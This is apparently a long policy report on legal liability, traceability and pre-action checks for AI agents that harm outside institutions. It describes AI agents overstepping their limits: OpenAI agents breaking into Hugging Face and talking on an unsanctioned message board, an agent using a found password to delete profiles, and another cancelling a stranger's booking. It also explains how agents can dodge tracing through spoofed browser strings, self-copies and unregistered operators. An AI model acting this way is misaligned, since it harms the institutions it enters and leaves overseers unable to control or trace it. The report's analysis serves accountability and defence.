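A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to the university. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 to make fault claims under national law easier to prove, and organisations as well as individuals could have relied on it. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. They could also have presumed that a defendant's fault led to the AI's output if the claimant proved that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, that the fault had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the harm.

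The recruitment agent is high-risk, so the university in Lyon could have asked for the agent's logs, but it would still have had to prove fault. A gym in Lisbon dealing with a booking assistant would have gained much less, because the assistant is not high-risk. The presumption of a causal link would then have applied only if the court considered that link excessively difficult to prove, and it would have applied against a private user only in limited circumstances.

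The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The same year, consumer and civil-society groups asked it to begin work on new liability rules for AI. Bertolini (2025), in a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommended replacing the proposal with strict liability for high-risk systems, under which the victim could pursue a single responsible operator. That would be better for the university than reviving the old text, because the university would not have to work out which of three companies was at fault. But the AI Act's definition of high-risk depends on intended use, so the rule would not cover most personal assistants that book, buy and cancel.

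### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face did not file either of the main lawsuits over the attack on it. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, called the attack a crime but said of legal action, "We don't want to". He explained that a company of about 200 people lacked the legal resources and did not want to spend its time that way (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). Instead, he asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to help Hugging Face's community build cyber-defences, and for the full records of what the agents had done. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

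Hugging Face is in a far better position than most victims, since OpenAI has admitted the agents were its own and published a technical report on the attack. But Delangue described OpenAI as a good partner, and a company may be reluctant to sue a partner. Most institutions would have weaker evidence and less money than Hugging Face, although they might have less to lose by suing.

Others have gone to court, both times in San Francisco Superior Court:

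| | The law group's suit | California's suit |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Claimant | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit | The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta |
| Legal basis | Unfair Competition Law, partly through the state's computer-crime statute | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |
| What it asks for | An injunction and legal fees | Changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties and surrender of profits |
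| Hugging Face's role | Not a party | Not a party |

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the computer-crime statute by knowingly causing its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and it relies on AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents. But AB 316 does not establish that OpenAI acted knowingly. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint tries to establish this by alleging that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The warnings that OpenAI's staff received in May, June and early July would be important evidence on that point, although none concerned a plan to attack Hugging Face.

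To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must itself have lost money or property. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST bases its claim on dozens of hours its staff diverted from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that such diverted staff time can be enough for an organisation to sue, so LASST has a reasonable argument that it can bring the case. However, AB 316 refers to AI that has harmed "the plaintiff", and OpenAI may object that the agents harmed Hugging Face, not a group that gave briefings about the attack.

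The suit would not compensate anyone even if it succeeded. LASST seeks no damages, and a private claimant under this law can recover only money or property that the defendant took. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that he hoped an injunction would change how the industry develops its models. An injunction might well prevent other break-ins, which would help the next victim more than compensation would, but Hugging Face would still pay for its own clean-up.

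Hugging Face could ask for more if it sued. The computer-crime statute allows the owner of a computer to claim damages, including the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, and courts may add legal fees. This is probably the best American route for an institution whose systems an agent has entered. The damages would cover most of the university's $15,000 bill for investigators, but the university would be unable to show knowledge, because nobody at the recruitment agency knew that the agent had found or used a password. OpenAI's position is unusual because its staff watched the same agents misbehave for weeks before the attack.

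California's case concerns OpenAI's conduct as a whole. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards and misled the public. Bonta calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the further claim that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance because they endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) quotes the allegation that the incident was "entirely foreseeable". If a court agreed, later claimants could cite its finding against another company that claimed nobody could have predicted such behaviour.

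The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. The penalties go to the state and the county, so institutions that have already paid would not get their money back from them. But the attorney general can investigate 80 incidents together, including ones whose victims could never afford a lawyer, and can examine management decisions that might be overlooked in a suit over one login.

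OpenAI disputes both cases. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called LASST's suit "completely without merit" and said California's appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to the latest of these reports, no court had ruled on LASST's claim by early October or on California's by mid-November.

### Can existing law cope?

Herbosch thinks it largely can. He argues that today's agents resemble ordinary products, and that the developer is usually the party best able to make them safer and to spread the cost through prices. A user who knows the risks and ignores them, such as a doctor who treats a patient solely on a chatbot's advice, should be held responsible for that choice. He also worries that making developers liable too readily would discourage useful products that benefit even people who never buy them. He would therefore adjust the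 law in only a few places, for example by treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a developer is liable without fault.

Negligence law is useful here because it does not require a regulator to predict what an agent will do, and it can cover any party in the chain, including a private user to whom the AI Act gives no duties. Courts can also consider an act and the management decisions behind it in the same case. But Herbosch's adjustments concern fault and proof, and the university's claim would probably fail in California because of the type of loss, even under strict liability for bad training data.

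*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) concludes that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. The university's case partly supports this view. Under American law, a component supplier is generally not liable for harm caused by the finished product unless the component itself was defective or the supplier played a substantial part in integrating it. A model provider can say that its model works properly for thousands of customers and that another company gave the model browser access and permission to delete things. This may be true, and sometimes it should be a good defence, but it is less convincing if the provider's own tests had shown that the model tends to exceed its instructions when it has such tools. Europe's new directive partly closes this gap by making component manufacturers liable, but only to individuals.

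The two views conflict less than they seem to. Herbosch mostly asks whether courts can assign responsibility, and they probably can when a case reaches judgment. But a victim with a $30,000 loss may never get that far. In most American civil cases each side pays its own lawyers, and an expert who can explain how a model came to delete the profiles might cost more than the claim is worth.

### Strict liability, safe harbours, funds and insurance

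If developers were strictly liable, the university would not have to prove carelessness. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggests doing this by treating the training and use of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts treat blasting with explosives. The traditional rule for such activities covers injury and property damage, so it would help a hospital whose equipment an agent had wrecked much more than a university that had paid for an investigation. A statute could make the costs of investigation and repair recoverable, which might matter more to an outside institution than the choice between strict liability and negligence.

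A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would have protected developers when professionals used their AI, provided the developers published information about how the AI works. This may encourage openness, and it makes sense where a trained professional stands between the AI and the client. But an outside institution would get no compensation under the Act, and might lose the only defendant with enough money to pay. A legislature could instead protect only companies that promptly notify the victim, hand over the relevant logs and reimburse basic repair costs. The university would then recover its $15,000 without a trial.

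A no-fault fund would pay without a lawsuit. The closest American precedent is the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It makes those responsible for a spill liable without fault, and it lets a business claim profits lost through damage to property or natural resources, even if the business did not own them. A hotel beside a polluted beach can therefore recover lost income, which the businesses near the Los Angeles gas leak could not. If the polluter does not pay, the claimant can turn to a fund financed mainly by a tax on oil. The fund can also pay when nobody knows which ship caused the spill.

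A similar levy on AI providers could have paid RubyGems during the four months when nobody knew whose agents had attacked it. But unlike oil on a beach, which shows that there has been a spill, a missing profile does not show that an AI agent deleted it. A fund that accepted every unexplained deletion would also pay for ordinary hacking and employees' mistakes, while one that required proof of an agent's involvement would exclude many of the institutions that most needed it. The fund could perhaps start with incidents that a provider has admitted, and recover the money from that provider afterwards.

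Insurance already pays some of these losses, depending on whose policy it is. The recruitment agency's liability insurance pays the university only if the agency is legally liable. Requiring every provider to buy such insurance would ensure that a liable company could pay, but it would not make more companies liable. Some of this cover may also disappear, because Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

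The university's own cyber policy is more promising because it can pay without anyone having to establish fault. With a $10,000 deductible, it might pay $20,000 of the loss, if its wording covers an intrusion that nobody intended. The university would bear the rest and perhaps pay a higher premium the next year, so victims as a group would still bear most of the cost. But the insurer can take over the university's claim and sue the companies behind the agent. It would face the same rules on financial loss, but an insurer that had paid 200 similar claims could afford the experts and would have a reason to investigate whether one company's agents had caused many of them.

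## Tracing an action to a responsible party

The university in Lyon has to find out whose agent deleted the graduates' profiles before it can ask anyone for its $30,000. Its server would have recorded a network address, a description of the browser, and a student's login. The record would probably look much the same if the student had deleted the profiles herself.

### What the institution sees

A network address, or IP address, identifies a connection to the internet. An agent running on its user's laptop has the same address as the user. An agent running in a data centre has an address that belongs to a cloud company, which may have rented that address to another customer a week earlier. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that the cloud company and its customer may both publish the same address as their own, which leaves little evidence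 of which one sent a request.

The user-agent string, the line of text that names the visitor's browser, is even less reliable. Google estimates that changing it in an ordinary copy of Chrome takes less than a minute. An agent may present itself as a standard browser for an honest reason, such as getting pages to display properly. If an agent logs in with the owner's password, the login shows only whose account it used. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation, because the outside service cannot tell the agent from the person.

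An institution that relies on these clues can also miscount its visitors. PPC Land reports that one question to the chatbot Grok set off 16 requests from 12 addresses, all imitating human browsers. It also cites an estimate by DataDome that 80% of AI agents do not identify themselves properly. DataDome sells bot-detection software, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

### The parts of a trace

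An agent identifier is a checkable label on a request that identifies which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. Alan Chan and colleagues developed the idea in a series of papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs, along with an "agent card" containing more information. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would give each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, just as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier would let someone stop the particular agent causing harm.

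But any program can copy a label, so the institution needs a way to check it, such as a cryptographic signature. The agent's provider keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key on its website. Its software uses the secret key to sign chosen parts of each request. The institution fetches the public key and runs a calculation that succeeds only if someone with the secret key signed exactly those parts. Web Bot Auth, the proposed standard that Meunier and Major are drafting, works this way. They warn that a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

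Authorisation needs a delegation record, which states who allowed the agent to do what, and until when. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues want outside services to be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. A service can't verify any of this from a shared password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* favours an access token, a digital pass that names both the user and the agent, so that the institution's records distinguish between them.

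The institution and the provider both need logs that share a reference number. The institution knows what changed and the provider knows what the user asked for, but they can combine this information only if they can find the same event in their logs.

### One request from user to institution

Suppose Marta, a member of the Lisbon gym, uses an assistant that runs on its provider's servers. On Monday she asks it to get her into Thursday's class. On the gym's login page, she allows it to make and cancel her own bookings until noon on Friday. At 9:14 on Tuesday, the assistant sends the gym's software a request to cancel reservation 5521, which belongs to another member.

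| Field | In this request | What the gym can check | What the gym still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | The provider's web address | The public key there fits the signature | Whether the provider is honest |
| Times | Signed at 9:14, expires at 9:19 | The signature is recent | Whether someone has copied it since |
| Signed parts | The gym's site, the command, the page, the reservation number | Nobody has altered them | Why the agent sent them |
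| Agent identifier | Session 7Q2 | The provider signed this label | What else the session has done |
| Delegation record | Marta, this agent, her own bookings, until noon on Friday | The gym's login service issued it, and it is still valid | What Marta told the agent |
| Reference number | G-20418 | It matches an entry in the gym's log | Whether the provider kept its own entry |

When the other member complains a week later, the gym can look up reservation 5521, find the cancellation and send the provider the reference number. The provider can then find the session and Marta's instruction. The gym can also show that the agent went beyond its authority, since Marta had allowed it to cancel only her own bookings. Because the trace only records requests, it would not have kept the other member's place, but it would have shown the gym whom to ask.

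A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers, and the draft standard permits one that covers little more than the website's name. Anyone who obtained such a signature could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired, and the draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. For example, a signature from a harmless request for the timetable could be attached to a cancellation. OpenAI has gone beyond this minimum. A request from ChatGPT's agent that Willison inspected in August 2025 had a signature that covered the site, the command and the page, expired after an hour, and included a one-time number that can help a site detect copies.

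That signature did not cover the body of the message, which usually carries the contents of a form. The draft makes signing the body optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. If Marta's agent had put the reservation number in an unsigned body, the gym could have shown that the provider signed a cancellation, but not which reservation it named. Agents that make changes therefore need more protection than the standard's minimum.

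### Which schemes are in use

Companies already use Web Bot Auth, although the standard is unfinished. OpenAI signs the requests that its cloud browser makes for ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* lists Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel as services that verify these signatures automatically. A small shop that already uses one of these services for hosting or protection may therefore be able to recognise the agent without writing software. Amazon's cloud business added verification to its firewall in November 2025 (AWS, 2025). Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs requests by default.

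Google is still experimenting with Web Bot Auth. In *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, Google explains that it signs only some of its agent's requests and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses as well. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft as a working-group document on 1 September 2026, according to its *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

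These signatures identify a service, and the institution must still ask that service which user was behind the request. According to OpenAI's instructions, the same traffic can appear as "dots, OpenAI" at Cloudflare, "ChatGPT Agent" at Akamai and "chatgpt-operator" at Vercel. Two institutions checking whether the same company's agents had visited them would do better to compare the signer's web address rather than these names.

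Payment networks have gone further. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, asking how a merchant can know that the consumer authorised a purchase and that the agent followed instructions. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, helps with the first question. According to Eco, it gives the merchant signed information about what the agent intends to do, who the consumer is and, optionally, how they will pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay accepts payments only from registered agents. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, developed with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents it as a way to tell whether an agent did exactly what the customer asked.

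Google's Agent Payments Protocol comes closest to the full trace. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that the customer's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and that the protocol returns a receipt, so the parties can match the two. PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale* notes that Visa's approach works with existing cards and merchants' existing payment systems, which should speed adoption. But none of these schemes helps a police tip line or an open-source project, because neither takes payment.

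The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) might eventually help such institutions. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a concept paper, and many of its questions are basic, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to withdraw a key. The planned project would examine logs that link an action to the agent, and the agent to the human who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that NIST received over 600 responses and is planning a demonstration. The concept paper mainly covers agents inside an enterprise. A company that kept such logs could answer an outsider's questions much faster, but a voluntary standard would not require it to answer.

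*AI Identity*, a review from April 2026, found no technical standard that covers a delegation from start to finish. The payment protocols cover part of the process for purchases, and Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation.

### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat applications, five were browser agents and 13 were tools for automating business tasks. For 21 of the 30, it found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI.

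Seven agents used stable, published user-agent strings and IP addresses that a website could check. Six used home or local IP addresses and user-agent strings resembling Chrome's, which made them look like ordinary visitors. At least 17 belonged to neither group. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Browser Use's maker advertised that the agent could browse "like a human".

The index records what companies have documented. Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behaved, so some agents may identify themselves even though their makers haven't documented it. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies gave substantive comments. The sample also leaves out agents that companies use only internally, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

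The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page still gives the same cut-off date. The Index's finding that only one agent signs requests is probably out of date, since Google now signs some of its agent's traffic, but there is no comparable update for the other figures. The Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry notes that the agent's requests can carry a generic Chrome-like string alongside the signature. Although this agent is the most identifiable in the sample, a website that checked only the string would mistake it for a person.

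### What counts as one agent

An identifier must refer to something, and it is hard to say what counts as one agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release share their model's hash, a short code computed from the numbers that make up the model. If the gym blocked the hash of Claude Opus 4.6, it would shut out every other member whose assistant used that model. A label for each session would be too narrow, because the same agent may have a new label an hour later. The gym would need to identify both the user's account with the provider, to stop repeated misuse, and the session, to find out what happened.

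Tracing an action becomes harder when agents copy themselves or use other agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and uses a group of small open-source agents. Together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection.

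Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action to a human who may be responsible for it. "Thick" identification separates AIs into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish them directly. They consider the thick kind necessary because users and developers often cannot predict or supervise what an agent does. They argue by analogy that if the law could punish only employers, a worker planning a crime would have no legal reason to stop.

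One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its legal acts would carry a digital certificate traceable to its owners. AIs trying to keep their company's money and computing power would have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources and disappear.

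The certificate could be very useful for contracts, because a court can refuse to recognise an agreement that lacks one. It would help much less with deletions and break-ins, which take effect whether or not the law recognises them. Competition between A-corps would also bring benefits only in the long run, after some of them had harmed other people. For an institution seeking repairs or compensation, thin identification is more urgent, and a legislature could require it without creating a new kind of company.

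Even minimal identification becomes difficult when an agent hands work to another company's agent. Anita Srinivasan (2026) describes a coordinator that chooses specialist agents while it works, so no human selects the combination. A company may not know which agents acted for it. If the last agent in the chain deletes a record, a signature on the final request identifies that agent's provider but not the person who set the task.

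Web Bot Auth allows several signatures on one request. A later signer can include an earlier signature in what it signs, which preserves evidence that another party contributed. But Meunier and Major specify that this does not express delegation or consent, so each handover would need its own record. The number of records could be large. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the OpenAI agents using the unsanctioned message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

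*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a company cannot solve this by supervising its own agents more closely. An organisation that runs every agent can impose a common record, and organisations that share a platform can agree on one. On the open internet, no authority governs all the agents, and many of the necessary controls are outside the deploying company's reach. The gym and the university are both in this situation.

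### Agents with no identifiable owner

Lopez (2026) observes in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue over the Hugging Face attack because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez then imagines an agent called Lucy that has its own cryptocurrency and has copied itself to a rented server. Nobody has documented such a system, though Lopez argues that current technology would allow one.

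The agent, Lucy, would still be running on somebody's computer. The victim could trace the IP address to the company renting out the server and ask it to shut Lucy down. This would not identify anyone able to pay for the damage, and a copy might already be running elsewhere. But it might stop the immediate harm, which is one reason to keep IP addresses even after signatures become common.

A more ordinary problem is an owner who exists but does not want to be found, like the anonymous operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer. The Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project on 10 November 2026, is meant to do for agents roughly what domain names do for websites. Lopez hopes it will help trace an agent to the person who launched it, but an operator who wanted to stay hidden would presumably not register, or would register under a new name after each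 incident. Meunier and Major concede that Web Bot Auth has the same weakness, because an agent can abandon one web address and start using another.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it easier to avoid being traced. The model's developer may never see the resulting requests, and a user can remove any safeguards or labels in the surrounding software. However, that software, not the model, signs requests. Requests from an open-weight model using a hosted browser could carry the host's signature, while those from a closed model connected to OpenClaw on someone's laptop might carry none. Who runs the browser may therefore matter more for tracing than whether the model is open.

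### Privacy and control of the lists

Putting the user's name on every request would be the easiest way to make an agent traceable, but it would also let websites track that person across the internet, including when they read about an illness or look for another job. Meunier and Major therefore advise against tying a signing key to an individual. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

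A sensible compromise is to identify the user by a code that works like a car's number plate. The institution sees the provider and the code, and the provider reveals the user only for a good reason, such as a documented loss or a court order. The code should be different on each website so that sites cannot combine their records. The provider must keep a record linking each code to its user, and thieves or governments may want that database. In Marta's case, the gym already knew who she was, so another code would have revealed little more.

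Identity schemes also give power to whoever decides which identities to trust. On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare added Web Bot Auth to its verified bots programme, made blocking the default for AI crawlers, and started testing a system for charging them. Crawlbase (2026) considers the timing deliberate and predicts a web in which signed and unsigned visitors get different access. Crawlbase sells tools for collecting data from websites, so it would lose from such a change. But its concern is reasonable, because a Cloudflare employee and a Google employee wrote the Web Bot Auth draft, and both companies run services that depend on telling bots apart.

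Default settings can be as influential as formal rules. AWS's firewall automatically lets verified agents through. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a category of "signed agents", which act for individual users and must follow Cloudflare's policy to qualify. A small website cannot investigate every new agent, so it will probably accept such a list unchanged. The developer of a new agent may then depend on a few firewall companies and payment networks to reach most of its potential customers. A public register with published criteria and a right of appeal, like the one in Senator Warner's bill, would reduce that dependence, but it would give a government agency similar power.

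### The case for requiring traceability by law

Voluntary schemes mostly cover companies that want their agents to be recognised. Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who makes or uses an agent might be held liable for its actions and so would, other things being equal, prefer them to be hard to trace. Perplexity chose not to reveal its agent because Amazon would have blocked it. The institution an agent deals with bears the harm from such a choice but has no say in it, which is the usual argument for legislation. Securities markets offer a precedent, since European firms must already report which of their algorithms carried out a trade.

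Srinivasan proposes three rules. Companies would have to log each handover between agents, including the instructions, the output and the developer. Every agent would need a verifiable identity traceable to its developer. Legislators would decide in advance how several developers share liability, perhaps by presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible. She argues that without the logs a court would have no evidence for dividing the blame. Her rules would help the university far more if it could also see the logs, and if the rules made agents traceable to their users as well as their developers.

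Congress has several bills that would do part of this:

- The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require bots to disclose their identity and purpose. TollBit's *New federal bill could help websites take control of their content back* (2026) notes that it covers every type of website, whereas a similar New York bill protects only news publishers. The Office of Representative Laurel Lee's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) text relies on "a valid and accurate user-agent string", which a website cannot verify on its own.
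- Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would require agents to show websites that they have valid authorisation, and would direct NIST to identify technical standards, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Paubox adds that the draft makes providers link each agent to its human operator's identity. This is close to a delegation record, but the bill covers only large platforms.
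- The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. Lopez treats tracing as a separate piece of the problem, and a victim would need it before it could use the new liability.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose agents were behind the largest documented break-ins, would probably obey a law requiring agents to sign their requests. In the case of the false murder tip in Philadelphia, for example, Anthropic had deliberately sent its model to live web pages, so the site could have used a signature to identify which company to contact at once, instead of nearly three months later. Criminals will not sign their requests, however, and websites cannot simply turn away unsigned visitors, because nearly all human visitors are unsigned too.

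Signing would have been less useful at Hugging Face, where the agents had found their own way onto the internet and their requests might well have bypassed any signing software. In such cases, it could help more to require companies to keep searchable records of the outside systems their agents contact, and to answer an institution that supplies a time and an address. OpenAI had to search billions of past runs to find the Medicare breach. Companies would also have to keep the records long enough for outsiders to investigate. Outsiders needed four months to trace the RubyGems packages, so a company that deleted its records after 90 days would have lost the evidence about a month too early.

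This kind of duty suits companies that run agents on their own servers, but it is harder to apply to someone like Bird, whose assistant reached the gym through OpenClaw. The best record outside his own equipment might be the text Anthropic's model produced, if Anthropic still had it. To trace the cancellation from the gym's side, Anthropic might have to search many customers' private conversations for one reservation number. Such a search might be justified if an agent had deleted a hospital record, but hardly for a lost place in a pilates class.

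## Checking an action before it takes effect

A trace helps only after an action has taken effect. A point-of-action check is a test that an action must pass immediately before that.

### Governing the act

A point-of-action check examines only what an agent is about to do, whereas much of the work on making agents safe tries to improve or monitor their reasoning. Jakob Salfeld-Nebgen sets out this approach in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* and models it on existing rules for people with dangerous powers. In his account, a prescription for a controlled drug depends on a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and the prescriber's registration with the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), each from a different source.

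Notarised documents add a second safeguard by stating the date, the parties and the transaction, so nobody can use them to support a different sale. Companies add a third by having one employee approve an invoice and another pay it. Accountants call this separation of duties, and the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson worked out in 1987 how business software could enforce it.

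Software that monitors an agent can see which tool it is calling and with what details, so it can block a forbidden tool or a suspicious number of requests. But a request to cancel gym reservation 5521 looks the same whether the reservation belongs to the user or to a stranger. Finding out whose it is requires the gym's records.

### The attestation model, step by step

An attestation is an independent source's signed statement that a fact needed for an action is true. In Salfeld-Nebgen's model, the agent collects attestations and takes them to a program called the hub, and only the hub can authorise the action.

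1. The agent declares what it wants to do. The hub replies with a random identifier for that one request and a list of the facts that need proof.
2. The agent takes the identifier to each source. The source checks its fact and signs a statement that contains the fact, the identifier, the source's own name and an expiry time.
3. The agent gives the statements to the hub, which checks that the signatures are valid, that every statement carries the right identifier, and that none has expired or is missing.
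4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the facts. The same facts always produce the same answer, and the answer is no unless the rule permits the act.
5. If the answer is yes, the hub performs the act or gives the agent a permission limited to it. It then records the decision and the evidence in a log that links each entry to the earlier ones, so anyone who alters an old entry invalidates those that follow.

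The agent cannot forge the evidence because it does not have the sources' signing keys. It also cannot reuse one patient's clearance for another, because the identifiers would differ. When a fact, such as a dose, must be calculated, the agent may run approved code and submit proof that it ran the code correctly.

This works only if the agent has no other way to perform the act. If someone had also given the agent a doctor's password for the prescribing system, it could bypass the hub.

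### A refused prescription

Salfeld-Nebgen gives a rule for prescribing but does not work through an example of a refusal. Suppose a clinic's agent asks at noon to prescribe an opioid to a 54-year-old who recently transferred from another clinic. The agent has collected statements from three services, and all the statements expire at 12:05.

| Condition in the rule | Source of the proof | Result at noon |
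|---|---|---|
| The patient is at least 18 | Patient-record system | Met |
| The drug is safe with the patient's other drugs | Drug-interaction service | Met |
| The prescriber's DEA registration is valid | DEA-licence service | Met |
| The registration covers this class of controlled drug | DEA-licence service | Met |
| The old clinic has released a transferred patient's records | The hub's signed receipt for that earlier act | Missing |

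The hub refuses the request because the agent has no receipt showing that the records were released, even though the agent may be right that the patient needs the drug. The agent then requests the release, which is a governed act with its own conditions, and has the receipt by 12:20. The other statements have expired by then, so the agent must collect them again. If the new records show that the old clinic had prescribed a sedative that is dangerous with opioids, the interaction service will not clear the drug, and the hub will refuse again, this time because the combination could harm the patient.

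US rules already require an electronic signature, but the attestations would show that these facts held even if the doctor signed in a hurry.

The design is still a proof of concept. Salfeld-Nebgen has published working code, but he reports no trial in a clinic and no figures for delays, mistaken refusals or errors prevented. The design is plausible because the individual techniques are old and well tested, but nobody yet knows how well it would work on a busy ward.

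### Listing what an agent can do

Somebody must decide which actions need a check. Nannini and colleagues recommend that an agent's provider first list everything the agent can do to the outside world, along with the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The provider then works out which laws each action triggers. Four of their eight examples show how much the answer varies:

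| What the agent does | EU law triggered | One resulting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up a customer's order and emails a confirmation | General Data Protection Regulation | Have a lawful basis for using the data |
| Flags a user's post on a platform and makes it less visible | Digital Services Act | Give the user reasons |
| Repairs control systems at an energy company by itself | NIS2, the network-security directive | Report a significant incident within 24 hours |
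| Suggests diagnoses from a patient's notes | Medical Device Regulation | Pass a conformity assessment |

All four agents could use the same model and much the same software. The legal differences come from what they do and to whom, which supports the view that it makes sense to apply rules to individual actions. Another example is less convincing because it applies strict product liability to a client's losses from out-of-date financial advice, although the new directive does not generally cover purely financial loss.

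The list can also guide the agent while it runs. Nannini and colleagues suggest arranging it in four levels: a field such as customer service, a process such as complaints, a type of decision such as a refund, and the individual refund. Each level passes its legal and risk labels down to the next. The software then adds details of the case, such as the model's confidence, so one refund may go through automatically while another waits for a person.

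The Spanish data protection authority has adopted a rougher test, a rule of thumb that an agent should not do all three of these things without human oversight: handle untrusted input, have access to sensitive data, and take actions that affect people. Bird's assistant probably did all three, since it read outside websites, used his email and acted alone.

The weakness of an inventory is that agents find actions nobody listed. A provider would have listed "cancel the user's reservation" but is unlikely to have listed "cancel a stranger's reservation". The list would have protected the stranger only if software outside the model had blocked every action not on it. Nannini and colleagues favour enforcing permissions in such software, so that an agent which sorts email, for example, can read messages but has no means of sending or deleting them.

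### Ceilings on what an agent may do alone

A ceiling limits the damage from an action without anyone having to establish whether the action is right. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose one for agents that deal with customers. An agent may act alone only if

v(a) ≤ κ(s)

Here a is the action, v(a) is the size of its consequences, s is the agent, and κ(s) is the ceiling for that agent. Anything larger goes to a person for approval. Because many small actions can add up, a second ceiling applies to the total over a recent period of length Δ:

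sum of v(a) for all actions between t − Δ and t ≤ K(s)

Suppose an airline lets its agent refund up to €100 at a time and €1,000 in any 24 hours. A request for a €140 refund goes to an employee for approval. The agent can issue eleven €90 refunds within 24 hours, for a total of €990. A twelfth would bring the total to €1,080, so the agent must stop acting alone until somebody has reviewed its actions. Brokers' limits on orders work in much the same way.

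Aldridge and Krawciw keep this control separate from any test of the model's confidence, because an agent can be highly confident and still be wrong. They want someone other than the agent's developers to set the ceiling, and they want it to be much lower for an agent that executes hard-to-reverse actions itself than for one that only drafts them. They would also add up the actions of all agents that share a model, since one faulty update could affect every agent at once.

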